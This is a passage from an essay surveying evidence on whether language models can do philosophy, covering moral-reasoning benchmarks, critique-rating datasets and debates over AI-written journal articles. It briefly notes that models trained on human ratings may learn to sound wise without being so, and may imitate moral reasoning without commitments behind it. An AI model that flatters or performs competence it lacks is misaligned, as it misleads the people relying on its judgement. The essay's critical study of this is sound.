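One commenter on Dai's 2019 post suggested testing models of philosophy without first understanding what philosophy is. Researchers would build a series of increasingly good models and compare their results with human reasoning kept out of the training data, with one another, and with the reasoning of people working under protected conditions. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, the researchers could trust them more and choose actions that most of the models approved. The models wouldn't have to give identical answers, as long as each judged the others' answers acceptable and not disastrous. The commenter was optimistic that this would produce something good fairly early, but admitted that the optimism might be motivated.

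Held-out debates would catch a model that had only memorised its training data. They wouldn't distinguish Ruth's rule from Ben's, because they also stop at four counterexamples, so all three rules would pass. Comparing models could do better. If one model had learned Ruth's rule and another Ben's, they would disagree on a question with seven counterexamples, and researchers would know that something needed attention.

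Agreement among models is harder to interpret. Suppose five models each get one question in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong about a given question is one in 100,000. If they all learned the same errors from the same books, the chance is one in ten. Models trained on largely the same literature are probably closer to the second case, at least for mistakes common in that literature.

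The comparison with protected human reasoning is the most informative part of the proposal, because researchers could ask people about cases that no record covers. For example, they could give Ruth seven counterexamples and see what she does. But asking people is slow, and it works only for cases that somebody thinks to ask about.

Dai replies that it would be easy to miss an error in the models because nobody knew to test for it. He says the models could fail on "entire classes of philosophical problems" that nobody has yet realised exist. In the toy example we know what to test, because we know that the number of counterexamples matters, but we don't know which features of a situation change real philosophers' minds.

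He granted that the proposal could work but considered it much riskier than two alternatives. One was to reach an explicit understanding of philosophy first. The other was to put a group of the best AI researchers, philosophers and others somewhere safe and productive, and let them decide, without time pressure, whether and when to delegate to other reasoning processes.

The objection about unknown classes of problem also applies to this group, because people can miss a whole class of problem for centuries. Dai could answer that people sometimes notice eventually, as they did with the definition of knowledge, while a copy without C might never notice. That answer is reasonable, but it assumes that the copy lacks C, which is the point in dispute.

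### The comparison with AI-drawn hands

Dai returned to the problem in January 2024 with an analogy that doesn't depend on hidden states. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he describes experimenting with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. It produced impressive landscapes, but it often drew hands with four or six fingers, or with two thumbs. People had been trying to fix this since at least 2022, with limited success. Dai thought future AIs might be similarly bad at philosophy compared with science and technology, and he compared the two problems factor by factor:

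| Factor | Drawing hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good training examples | Scarce | Scarce |
| Unhelpful examples | Many tiny, blurred hands | Many texts labelled "philosophy" |
| Share of the training data | Low | Low |
| Making more good examples | Easy, by photographing hands | Neither quick nor easy |
| Explicit understanding | Good | Poor |
| Recognising success | Easy | Hard |

Philosophy has the first three factors, which help explain why hands were difficult in 2024, but none of the last three, which led Dai to expect that hands would not be very difficult in the long run.

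Recognising success is probably the most important factor, because developers need it to use the others. A commenter pointed out that almost anyone can easily judge a picture of a hand, and that people will broadly agree, so developers can pick out good pictures from a large, messy collection. The commenter said that people can't reliably tell which examples of philosophy are good, so it may be unclear whether a collection contains any. Dai replied that he was uncertain whether good examples exist but are hard to find, or whether people can't identify them.

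Another commenter suggested that the landscapes might have been just as bad as the hands, and that people notice mistakes in hands more readily. Dai answered that human artists who could paint landscapes that well would not get the number of fingers wrong, so the models' abilities were still unusually lopsided. But whether or not the suggestion is true of landscapes, it is worrying for philosophy, because a bad argument may look fine to most readers and so not draw the complaints that six-fingered hands did.

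Dai describes one fix in which users put the word "hands" in a list of things they didn't want. The program then produced fewer hands, and those it did produce looked better. Dai passes on the explanation that the program was "trying less hard" and kept to the typical hands that were most common in its training data. A model that kept to familiar philosophical questions could similarly seem to have improved without being any better at unfamiliar ones.

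AI-drawn hands have since become "a lot better", as Dai noted in a later comment on his post. He expected this, so it doesn't count against the analogy, but how much it supports his view of philosophy depends on why hands improved. If developers looked at the bad hands and collected better pictures, they used advantages that philosophy lacks. If hands improved mainly because models became larger and better in general, philosophy might improve for the same reason. Even then, developers could see that the hands were better just by looking at them, and they can't check philosophy that easily.

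Dai's comment also reports that the leading models still couldn't count the fingers in a picture. There were eight, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered ten, which somebody might guess without looking, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve. Developers have since replaced these models, and counting fingers is very different from evaluating arguments. But AI systems had by then become much better at drawing hands, while leading models still made elementary mistakes about a picture of them, so we shouldn't assume that evaluation is easier to learn than generation.

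## How well do language models judge arguments and moral cases?

A model that could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones would be useful even if it never produced new ones, because developers could use it to sort arguments from other sources. Dai found it plausible that machine learning could approximate this part of philosophy. Testing this is difficult because there is no agreed set of correct answers. Researchers have compared models with experts' ratings, philosophers' checklists and ordinary people's preferences, and how well the models do depends heavily on the comparison.

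### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

People who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on whether a particular argument for or against it works. For example, a utilitarian and her opponent can both see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant if she has limited her theory to finite cases. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this idea. The dataset contains 442 short texts that defend a position, on subjects from ethics and the philosophy of mind to AI safety and voting, and 951 critiques of those texts. Models wrote about half of the critiques.

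Six people rated the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946, Caspar Oesterheld 211, and the other four between 25 and 130 each. They gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much of the position would fail if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. The product of the two is the share of the position that the critique refutes, so a critique with 0.5 for each refutes a quarter of it. The other scores are for correctness, clarity, irrelevant padding, whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and overall quality. Only arguments about the subject itself count towards strength, so a critique that only points out that most philosophers disagree gets zero for strength.

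One of the positions claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique objects that the second premise, that all her beliefs are true, implies the moral claim that whenever she believes somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

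Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9. Its explanation described the premise as a claim about a belief, but then treated a belief about an "ought" as enough to covertly introduce one. The mistaken critique resembles the usual reply to arguments of this sort, so a judge that relied on familiarity would rate it highly. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. They found that few-shot prompting (putting worked examples in the request) got models to reason much more thoroughly and avoid some but not all of these failures. They don't report how many it prevented.

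### Stronger models were better judges

To compare models, the team looked at pairs of critiques of the same position. A model received no penalty if it ranked the two as Cooper did. If it reversed them, the penalty was the difference between her scores, so it was only 0.02 for critiques she scored 0.45 and 0.43, but 1 for a perfect critique and a worthless one. The penalty for a tie was half that for a reversal.

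Across 856 pairs, GPT-5 had the lowest average loss, at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. Random scoring had an average loss of 0.173, which should be about half the maximum possible loss, so GPT-5's loss was roughly 23% of the maximum. GPT-4o was much closer to random, at 0.146, and a few small models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, did no better than random. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all of these models.

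Newer and larger models from the same company generally did better, and the ranking resembled rankings of general ability. Stronger models could have been worse judges, because they have learned to predict bad philosophy as well as good, and their developers might have trained them harder to please users or to avoid questioning accepted ideas. The result therefore supports the view that philosophical competence improves with general ability, at least for judging short critiques.

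Reasoning at length in writing before answering made little difference, though it has helped a great deal in mathematics. Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. The team's best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't generalize to conceptual questions. If so, training with checked rewards helps philosophy less than one might hope, though newer models might do better.

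A judge could also score well here without following the arguments, largely by recognising the author's style. The model-written critiques were mostly weak, and the team's own long critiques were almost always strong. The raters normally didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest model judges, which may have moved some of her scores towards theirs. However, the team deliberately added critiques on which the best model judges disagreed, which made the test harder.

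### How far the raters agreed

To compare models with people, the team used a different loss, roughly the average error across the seven scores. On the critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper rated, Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other raters, Alexander Kastner and Linh Chi Nguyen, were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. The team concluded that top models were beginning to approach expert performance.

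Four people also rated the same 52 critiques independently and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. They were supposed to change a rating only because of a point about the critique itself, not because the others disagreed. Before the discussion, individual raters' scores were between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the average of the final ratings. Afterwards they were between 0.058 and 0.069 away, while GPT-5's scores were 0.169 away. (These ranges include two people who rated only part of the set.) Most of the big disagreements were about what a text meant, and people with opposite views on a conclusion could still agree on how strong a critique of it was.

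Three large disagreements remained, one of them about how compelling an example was. The position was that poverty doesn't make people unfree, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that if one person is born without legs and another's legs are removed at birth by their government, it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings of this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. Rating arguments instead of conclusions reduces the role of intuition but can't remove it when the argument itself appeals to an intuition.

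The raters were also a small group of collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have given different results. Hours of discussion can correct misreadings but can also lead a group to agree on a mistake.

### One set of moral dilemmas, two verdicts

Researchers disagree more sharply about moral cases. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that current models are limited at moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar (2026) used the same dilemmas in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* and argue that models can match or exceed experts at identifying and weighing moral considerations.

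The original benchmark has 1,000 dilemmas, including cases where a person wants advice on an everyday problem and cases where an AI agent has to act on its own. Each dilemma has a checklist of at least 20 criteria. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the checklists, and a second expert reviewed each one. A criterion might be that the reasoning mentions a particular affected party or explains why one duty outweighs another. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful to the answer) to +3 (critically important). A language model, GPT-oss-120b, judged which criteria each tested model had met.

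The tested models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, all of which now have successors. They satisfied about 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only about 48% of those for logically weighing considerations. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5%, but the individual results in its table average 47.9%.) Scores on the benchmark barely correlated with scores in mathematics, code or general knowledge, and in several model families the smaller models beat the largest one. These results look inconsistent with the finding that stronger models judge critiques better.

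Part of the explanation is that Chiu and colleagues' main results grade the reasoning a model writes before its answer, not the answer itself. They suggest that larger models may meet fewer criteria because they leave more of their reasoning unwritten. For closed models such as GPT-5, the graded text was usually a generated summary of the reasoning. Zhu and Lazar report scores for open-ended answers instead, and the ranking changes drastically. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first among 13 models, with 75 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 comes last, with 63. When the reasoning was graded, Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all five kinds of criteria. The scoring isn't identical, but a reversal this large suggests that much of the original ranking reflected how models write up their reasoning.

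Zhu and Lazar's main complaint is that philosophers and models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis should consider, while the models wrote one analysis, which will naturally leave things out. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points by weight, although the same models' open-ended answers scored only 68 to 72. (All three models now have successors.)

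The checklists also contained points that the philosophers had missed. On 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the models made, summed over 11 models, and 2,542 that only the philosophers made. Most of the surplus was advice about good practice, such as separating facts from assumptions, which Zhu and Lazar concede may not count as substantive moral considerations. But the models also listed deception or manipulation 185 times where the philosophers hadn't, while the reverse happened 23 times.

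This is good evidence that the models can identify relevant considerations, but weaker evidence of judgement, because small models did about as well. Llama 3.1 8B, an old model that can run on a laptop, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either most of the points are easy to list, or the model that checked for matches accepted them too easily.

The wording of the criteria also affects scores. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of them, and the average score rose from 71 to 89.

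Suppose the checklist for the blood-pressure conversations included "explains whether choosing true statements for their effect on this patient could be manipulative". A more general version might be "considers the patient's autonomy". Almost any memo would meet the general criterion, including one that missed the possible manipulation entirely. Some of the original criteria probably were unfair, since they required a particular phrasing or combined several points. But more general criteria are almost by definition easier to meet, and generalizing can remove the part that took insight. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely distinguished between them.

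Zhu and Lazar say that nobody can tell whether a given score on the analysis task is better or worse than human, because they have no human scores to compare it with. The original benchmark does include roughly comparable scores for experts, who wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 dilemmas. The best analyses averaged 0.53 or 0.55, depending on which conclusion the writer had to defend. But the scale is unclear. The text describes scores from 0 to 100, while the printed formula gives values from −1 to 1, so 0.53 could mean about half of the available weight or about three-quarters. The experts did worse than the models on the first reading and slightly better on the second.

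Models scored high after the rewrite, so their low scores on the original benchmark don't show that they lack moral knowledge. The two papers mostly agree about which considerations models can mention, but neither has a good measure of whether models weigh them correctly, so the high scores don't show that models reason as well as experts.

### Finding what matters in a messy story

All these dilemmas make the moral problem explicit, which real cases often don't. The health service's instructions might describe the blood-pressure campaign as scheduling and message design, and the system would have to notice that choosing messages by simulation raises a moral question. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with two experiments.

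In the first, six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 published moral stories. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weight them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which their developers have since replaced. The researchers picked the best of four to six human answers for each story, and another 590 people without specialist training then compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the selected human answers on any question, and several did better. GPT-4o had the largest lead at identifying relevant features, 0.33 on a scale developers also use to score models, which means that people would prefer its answer about 58% of the time.

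The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories, with morally loaded words removed and the relevant features mixed with irrelevant detail. Three models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from slightly ahead to 0.35 behind, so people would prefer its answer only about 41% of the time. The answers from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were not significantly different from the human ones. Because the stories were both new and messier, we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing familiar material and how much from the irrelevant detail. Twelve stories are also a small sample, and these models are old. But the experiment does show that a test can overstate models' ability if its stories make the morally relevant features obvious.

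The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers, again with the best ones selected, and the assessors rated them no better than those of ordinary people. Perhaps expertise in moral philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps it does and untrained assessors can't recognise it, but the ratings can't show which.

The assessors did not agree with one another very strongly either. On average, about 73% of the people who compared a given pair of answers chose the more popular one, but if eight people chose by tossing coins, the larger group would still average about 64%. Kilov and colleagues confirmed that the agreement was better than chance, but many individual comparisons must have been close to a matter of taste.

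The same limitation applies to a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025), which Zhu and Lazar cite as finding that a language model can rival an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. Perceived expertise matters for predicting whom people will listen to, but it is weaker evidence of actual expertise than an expert's line-by-line assessment, because fluency, confidence and a sympathetic tone can make advice seem wiser. Developers train models on human ratings, so we should expect models to be unusually good at sounding wise whether or not they are.

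### Recognising a judge's philosophy

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents LePhilBench, the most recent of these tests. It uses 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Three annotators with legal training read all 220 opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether the author follows the text of a law or its purpose. They could also answer "hard to say". They agreed on 69% of the labels. Chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement, so their result was a little under halfway between chance and full agreement.

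Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.7-Max, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, labelled the same opinions. They agreed with the annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The models were more likely to answer "hard to say" where the annotators were divided. These models are much newer than those in the other studies, although GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash already have successors.

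In a second task, models used a judge's earlier writing to predict how that judge would answer the main question in a case. They saw the facts and a numerical profile of the judge's philosophy, but not the judge's name. Without a profile, they gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, probably because they remembered many of the cases. Their accuracy was exactly 50%, because the benchmark pairs every majority opinion with a dissent. With the profile, average accuracy rose to about 62%, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%. Average accuracy on dissents rose from 9% to 41%, so the models still got most of them wrong.

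So the models could recognise a legal philosophy and, to some extent, work out what follows from it. One would hope for this from imitation, since a model that predicts legal writing well has to be able to continue a textualist's argument. But a model could do perfectly on both tasks without having a view about whether the textualist or her opponent is right, because the benchmark doesn't test that.

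### Agreeing with raters who may share an error

The evidence about what models can produce is encouraging. They can list relevant considerations about as fully as experts do, the best ones can usually tell a strong critique from a weak one, and they can apply a philosophical position they have been given. They do fail on familiar-sounding mistakes and cluttered stories, but the models that failed are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the critique ratings suggest that newer models will fail less often. It is harder to say what a high score would justify us in believing.

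Haas and colleagues (2026), as described in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. They warn that tests of performance have a "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. For the same reason, grading the model's reasoning helps less than one might expect.

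Even a judge with perfect competence would not score perfectly against human raters. Suppose each rating is the true quality of an argument plus that rater's own error, and that the errors are independent of the true quality and of each other. If V is the variance of the true quality (how much it varies between arguments) and E is the variance of each rater's error, the correlation between two raters is

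r = V / (V + E)

A perfect judge reports the true quality exactly. Its correlation with one rater is

V / √(V × (V + E)) = √r

If two raters correlate at 0.5, even a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at only √0.5, or about 0.71. A model with a correlation of 0.65 might look mediocre and in fact be close to the ceiling. Averaging the ratings of four such raters would raise the ceiling to about 0.89, because independent errors partly cancel out. (Cooper and colleagues report losses, not correlations, so these figures don't apply directly to their dataset.)

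The calculation depends on the errors being independent, and in philosophy they may well not be. Raters have read the same books and taken similar courses. Suppose that every rating now has three parts: the true quality with variance 1, an error that all the raters share with variance 1, and a personal error with variance 2. Two raters still correlate at 0.5, because half of the total variance is common to both. Someone who saw only their ratings couldn't tell this case from the previous one. But the scores of the judges change:

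| Judge | Correlation with one rater |
|---|---|
| Reports the true quality exactly | 0.50 |
| Reports the true quality plus the shared error | 0.71 |

The judge that copies the raters' mistake reaches the supposed ceiling, while the perfect judge looks clearly worse. Hiring more raters from the same background doesn't fix this, because averaging their ratings reduces their personal errors but leaves the shared one.

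If the raters all assume that true and relevant reasons cannot manipulate anyone, they will score a model that identifies the problem with the blood-pressure conversations lower than one that misses it. Because the raters agree, the scores will also look reliable.

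## Can language models write philosophy that experts count as a contribution?

Judging arguments only requires responding to what others have written, but writing philosophy also requires finding something worth saying and making a case for it. An early test of this ability checked only whether a model could pass for one particular philosopher, which is easier.

### Passing for Daniel Dennett

Eric Schwitzgebel and two collaborators fine-tuned GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher best known for his theory of consciousness. (Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of chosen texts.) They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking the best ones. Readers then tried to tell which of the five answers to each question was Dennett's.

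Experts on Dennett's work were right about half the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers had expected the experts to do much better. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Ordinary research participants, who had to pick out the answer of an "actual human philosopher", did little better than chance.

If an expert recognised Dennett's answer on a share *k* of the questions and guessed among the five options on the rest, the success rate would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/5. For a success rate of one half, *k* is 0.375. So the experts did about as well as people who knew the answer to just under four of the ten questions and guessed on the rest. This slightly overstates the model's performance, because each question included four of its answers, and an expert could pick any of them over Dennett's.

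When an expert picks a machine answer as Dennett's, this shows only that the model can write like him. The answer could use his vocabulary and reach the conclusion he would be expected to reach, yet still depend on a bad inference. The test could even count good philosophy against the model, because if it had stated a decisive objection to Dennett's theory of consciousness, the experts would have known at once that the answer wasn't his. Even a model as weak as GPT-3 could imitate his style, so a newer model's ability to sound like a philosopher is very little evidence that it can reason like one.

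### What philosophers missed in GPT-4

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 American departments for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, asking whether models were useful to them. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and philosophers who had hardly used a language model tried GPT-4 during it on a topic of their choice. One philosopher called models "boring" and another called them "cowardly". Some found them useful for teaching undergraduates or learning about an unfamiliar subject, but none thought that models could reliably help with the hard thinking.

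The philosophers complained that models stayed neutral about everything, and that they were passive and incurious. The second complaint is more serious, because a model that waits for instructions is little help to someone who hasn't yet worked out what the problem is. The interviewees said their ideas usually started with something that bothered them, often in a conversation or a book. It might be a term that seemed to mean two things or a principle with an ugly consequence.

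Some of this may have come from post-training rather than a lack of ability. Developers had trained chat models to be agreeable and avoid taking sides, and a model trained that way might not volunteer an objection even if it could construct one. Models have since learned to reason at length before they answer, and they show signs of more initiative. Daily Nous' *New AI Model Has a Taste for Philosophy* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a list of the philosophers its model Claude Mythos Preview seems to bring up most often without prompting. That is a start, but mentioning a philosopher is much easier than finding a mistake in that philosopher's work.

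### An article that Claude mostly wrote

In 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that was mostly Claude's work. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, directed it. Goldstein, in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" who writes with a PhD student. He and Claude divided the work as follows:

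| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Thesis | Goldstein |
| Narrowing the topic | Goldstein |
| Arguments | Goldstein developed some, Claude the rest |
| Prose | Claude wrote most of it, Goldstein edited some |
| Corrections | Goldstein corrected some errors |
| Approval of each draft | Goldstein |

The journal lists Goldstein as the only author, and the acknowledgments at the end of the article mention Claude.

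At least one set of expert editors has judged a mostly AI-written article worth publishing, but we can't tell from one case how often the method works. The editors also knew that AI had written most of the article. Goldstein and the editor in chief, Jason Brennan, both described the publication as an experiment, and an editor interested in the experiment might accept a paper he would otherwise have rejected.

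Later that month the journal banned AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* gives the explanation that Seth Lazar, an associate editor, shared on X. (Lazar is also one of the two philosophers who defended models' moral reasoning against the low benchmark scores.) The explanation is that journals identify talented researchers as well as spreading new knowledge, and there are few other ways to identify talent but many other ways to spread knowledge.

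This reason applies whatever the quality of the article. If anything, it becomes stronger as AI-written articles get better, because a good article is then weaker evidence of the submitter's ability. The ban is therefore not evidence that the experiment failed as philosophy. Neither is the rule, reported in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, that AI tools cannot be authors or co-authors of submissions to the journal *Ethics*.

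### Schwitzgebel's case against AI-written papers

Schwitzgebel argued in July 2026 that AI-written submissions should be rejected. His starting premise is that philosophers lack the time and expertise to judge everything on its merits, so they have to rely on signs of quality, such as an expert human's authorship or publication in a good journal. He thinks authorship would count even if a human and a model had produced exactly the same text.

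He also argues that approving a text is not as good as writing it, because it is easy to let an imprecise word stand once it is on the page, and even experts aren't aware of everything that guides their own choice of words. If he is right, Goldstein's approval of each draft gives readers less assurance than if Goldstein had written it himself.

Dale Miller replied under the Daily Nous post that publication in *Ethics* would be such strong evidence of quality that it would hardly matter who wrote the paper. The commenter Grumpy Logician disagreed, arguing that published papers vary widely even at the top journals and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than any referee.

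A small calculation shows what their disagreement depends on. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an accepted paper is good = odds before refereeing × (share of good papers accepted ÷ share of bad papers accepted)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five papers by human experts is good but only one in fifty papers by AI is, and that the journal accepts 90% of good papers and 5% of bad ones. The ratio in brackets is then 18. An accepted paper has an 82% chance of being good if a human wrote it and 27% if an AI did, so authorship still matters a lot after refereeing. If the journal accepted only one bad paper in a thousand, the chances would be 99.6% and 95%, and Miller would be right. Actual refereeing is probably much closer to the first case.

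The argument also depends on the starting odds. If AI-written papers became as good on average as papers by human experts, authorship would stop being evidence of quality. Schwitzgebel says that human experts "think differently and better" than language models, though one commenter questioned both "differently" and "better". The claim is plausible for most papers by current models, but it could become false within a few years.

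Other philosophers raised practical problems. Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of experts' own words but points out that nobody can publicly verify who wrote a paper, so a rule requiring human authorship would depend on pledges and editors' hunches and favour authors whom editors already trust. Patrick Lin defends ignoring AI-assisted writing in online discussions simply as a way to limit how much one reads, since someone using AI can produce arguments faster than anybody can answer them.

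Another commenter described giving Claude a half-finished paper and finding some of the reasoning it produced hard to follow. The commenter would have assumed that a human author's passage made sense and worked through it, but couldn't tell whether Claude's was worth the effort. This is a particular problem for original philosophy, because new arguments are often difficult on first reading. Readers who give up on AI-written text as soon as it gets difficult will avoid a lot of nonsense but also miss any new arguments it contains.

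### What editors are receiving

Schuklenk (2026), who has edited *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, reports in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* that journals are receiving exponentially more submissions because AI has made drafting so fast. Most of the AI-written papers that editors notice are bad. The philosopher and editor Kenny Easwaran says in the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* that he has suspected about a dozen submissions of being AI-written. He found only one promising enough to send to a referee, though he sent out another before he realised. The rest tended to set up formal machinery that they never used, or to announce arguments that they never gave. About half of them argued that AI can't know anything or testify to anything.

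Daniel Greco has seen AI-written papers as both an editor and a referee, and says he has not yet come across a good one. They go on for pages without saying much, so he can recommend rejection without mentioning AI. Graham Harman recently reviewed an article in which at least half the sentences were essentially lists of terms.

Easwaran often found an interesting idea in the papers he rejected, and he wrote substantial comments on many of them because he wanted somebody to write a good version. He suspects that a person is behind any paper that makes a point and argues for it, sometimes someone writing in a second language or outside their discipline. In these cases the human may have supplied the best part of the paper and the model may have spoiled it. That is almost the opposite of Goldstein's experience, though Goldstein is an expert who could correct the model's mistakes.

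These reports are biased because editors are describing papers that *looked* AI-written. A good paper that Claude wrote and an expert polished might never raise suspicion. Authors also rarely disclose using AI. According to one commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument, a study of 75,000 academic papers found only 76 that disclosed AI assistance. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) criticizes philosophers' debates about AI for ignoring the structural problems facing scholars who are open about using it.

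Philosophers can't reliably tell by reading whether AI wrote a text, either. One referee was certain within about 20 minutes that AI had written most of a submission, but the editor wasn't convinced. Matthew Braham invited people to tell AI-written hotel reviews from human ones, and reported that his colleagues were right between 53% and 66% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Sam Duncan scored 75% without giving the test his full attention, and objected that hotel reviews are short and formulaic. A philosophy paper contains far more evidence for a reader to judge by, but its author also has more opportunity to remove signs of AI use.

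So the editors' reports are good evidence that papers written with little effort using AI are usually bad, but weak evidence about the best a model can do with an expert's help. Acceptance is also imperfect evidence, because a paper could pass peer review without much expert attention if a referee hands the report over to AI. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* warns philosophers not to do this. Some scholars also refuse on principle to read AI-written work. Inframethodology's *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel “Co-Authored” with ChatGPT* objects to crediting a model as an author, which leaves open whether Gunkel's paper is any good.

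### A competition for AI-written essays

A current competition avoids some of these problems by openly asking for AI-written philosophy. Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) invites each entrant to submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI must have generated most of each essay, though some human guidance is allowed, and entrants must explain in a separate report how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Herman Cappelen, as well as Easwaran and Greco, who both think journals should be able to publish a good AI-written paper.

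Forethought is paying for the contest, which will award $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to the top three essays. The judges can distribute another $5,000 for creative methods. The deadline is 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. An earlier contest, on automating wisdom and philosophy, gives some idea of how quickly expectations have changed. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* remarks that only one of the 90 entries was obviously just the work of a language model.

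If the judges say the winning essay would be publishable in a good journal, that would be better evidence than Goldstein's article in one respect, because a dozen or more philosophers will have assessed a whole field of entries. It still wouldn't show that models write good philosophy reliably. If an entrant generates 200 essays, each with a 1% chance of impressing the judges, the chance that at least one would impress them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the entrant has to find that essay, which takes philosophical judgement. The reports on method should show whether a person or a model picked it, which makes them at least as informative as the essays.

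They may also show whether the winning methods are likely to last. An entrant might win by working around a weakness that AI companies will soon fix, such as a habit of padding. A method that made any model better at philosophy would be much more interesting.

A bad result would be hard to interpret too. The prizes are small compared with the effort a serious attempt might take, and the entrants will be using models from October 2026 or earlier. Since every entry is supposed to be mostly AI-generated, the judges will have to compare the essays with their general sense of what human philosophers write, unless the organisers add some human essays as a control.

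The philosopher Brian Leiter raises a different concern in Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026). He calls the judges good but notes that they lean towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. Much of the work in a technical paper consists of proofs, and developers have trained models heavily on mathematics whose answers can be checked. A winning essay in formal epistemology (the study of belief using probability and logic) would therefore be weak evidence that a model could write well about manipulation.

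Some philosophers would say that no result could show that a model had contributed to philosophy. Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, argues that philosophy doesn't accumulate truths, because philosophers have disagreed about every important subject for millennia and supposedly refuted theories keep coming back. He thinks philosophy is closer to literature and expresses its author's history and outlook. On this view, it matters where an idea came from, and a model has no outlook of its own to express.

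One reply is that Kaufman has looked only at the questions that remain. Whether matter is made of atoms once counted as a philosophical question, and it became part of physics when people could answer it. A.B. Jimenez-Cordero gives a more useful reply here, that philosophers accumulate results even where they don't agree on the truth. They know which arguments fail and why. Much of the work is what Jimenez-Cordero calls "combinatorial mapping", in which philosophers try objections to a view until one succeeds, then look for a version of the view that survives it. He expects AI to become superhuman at this, because the main difficulty is the number of combinations.

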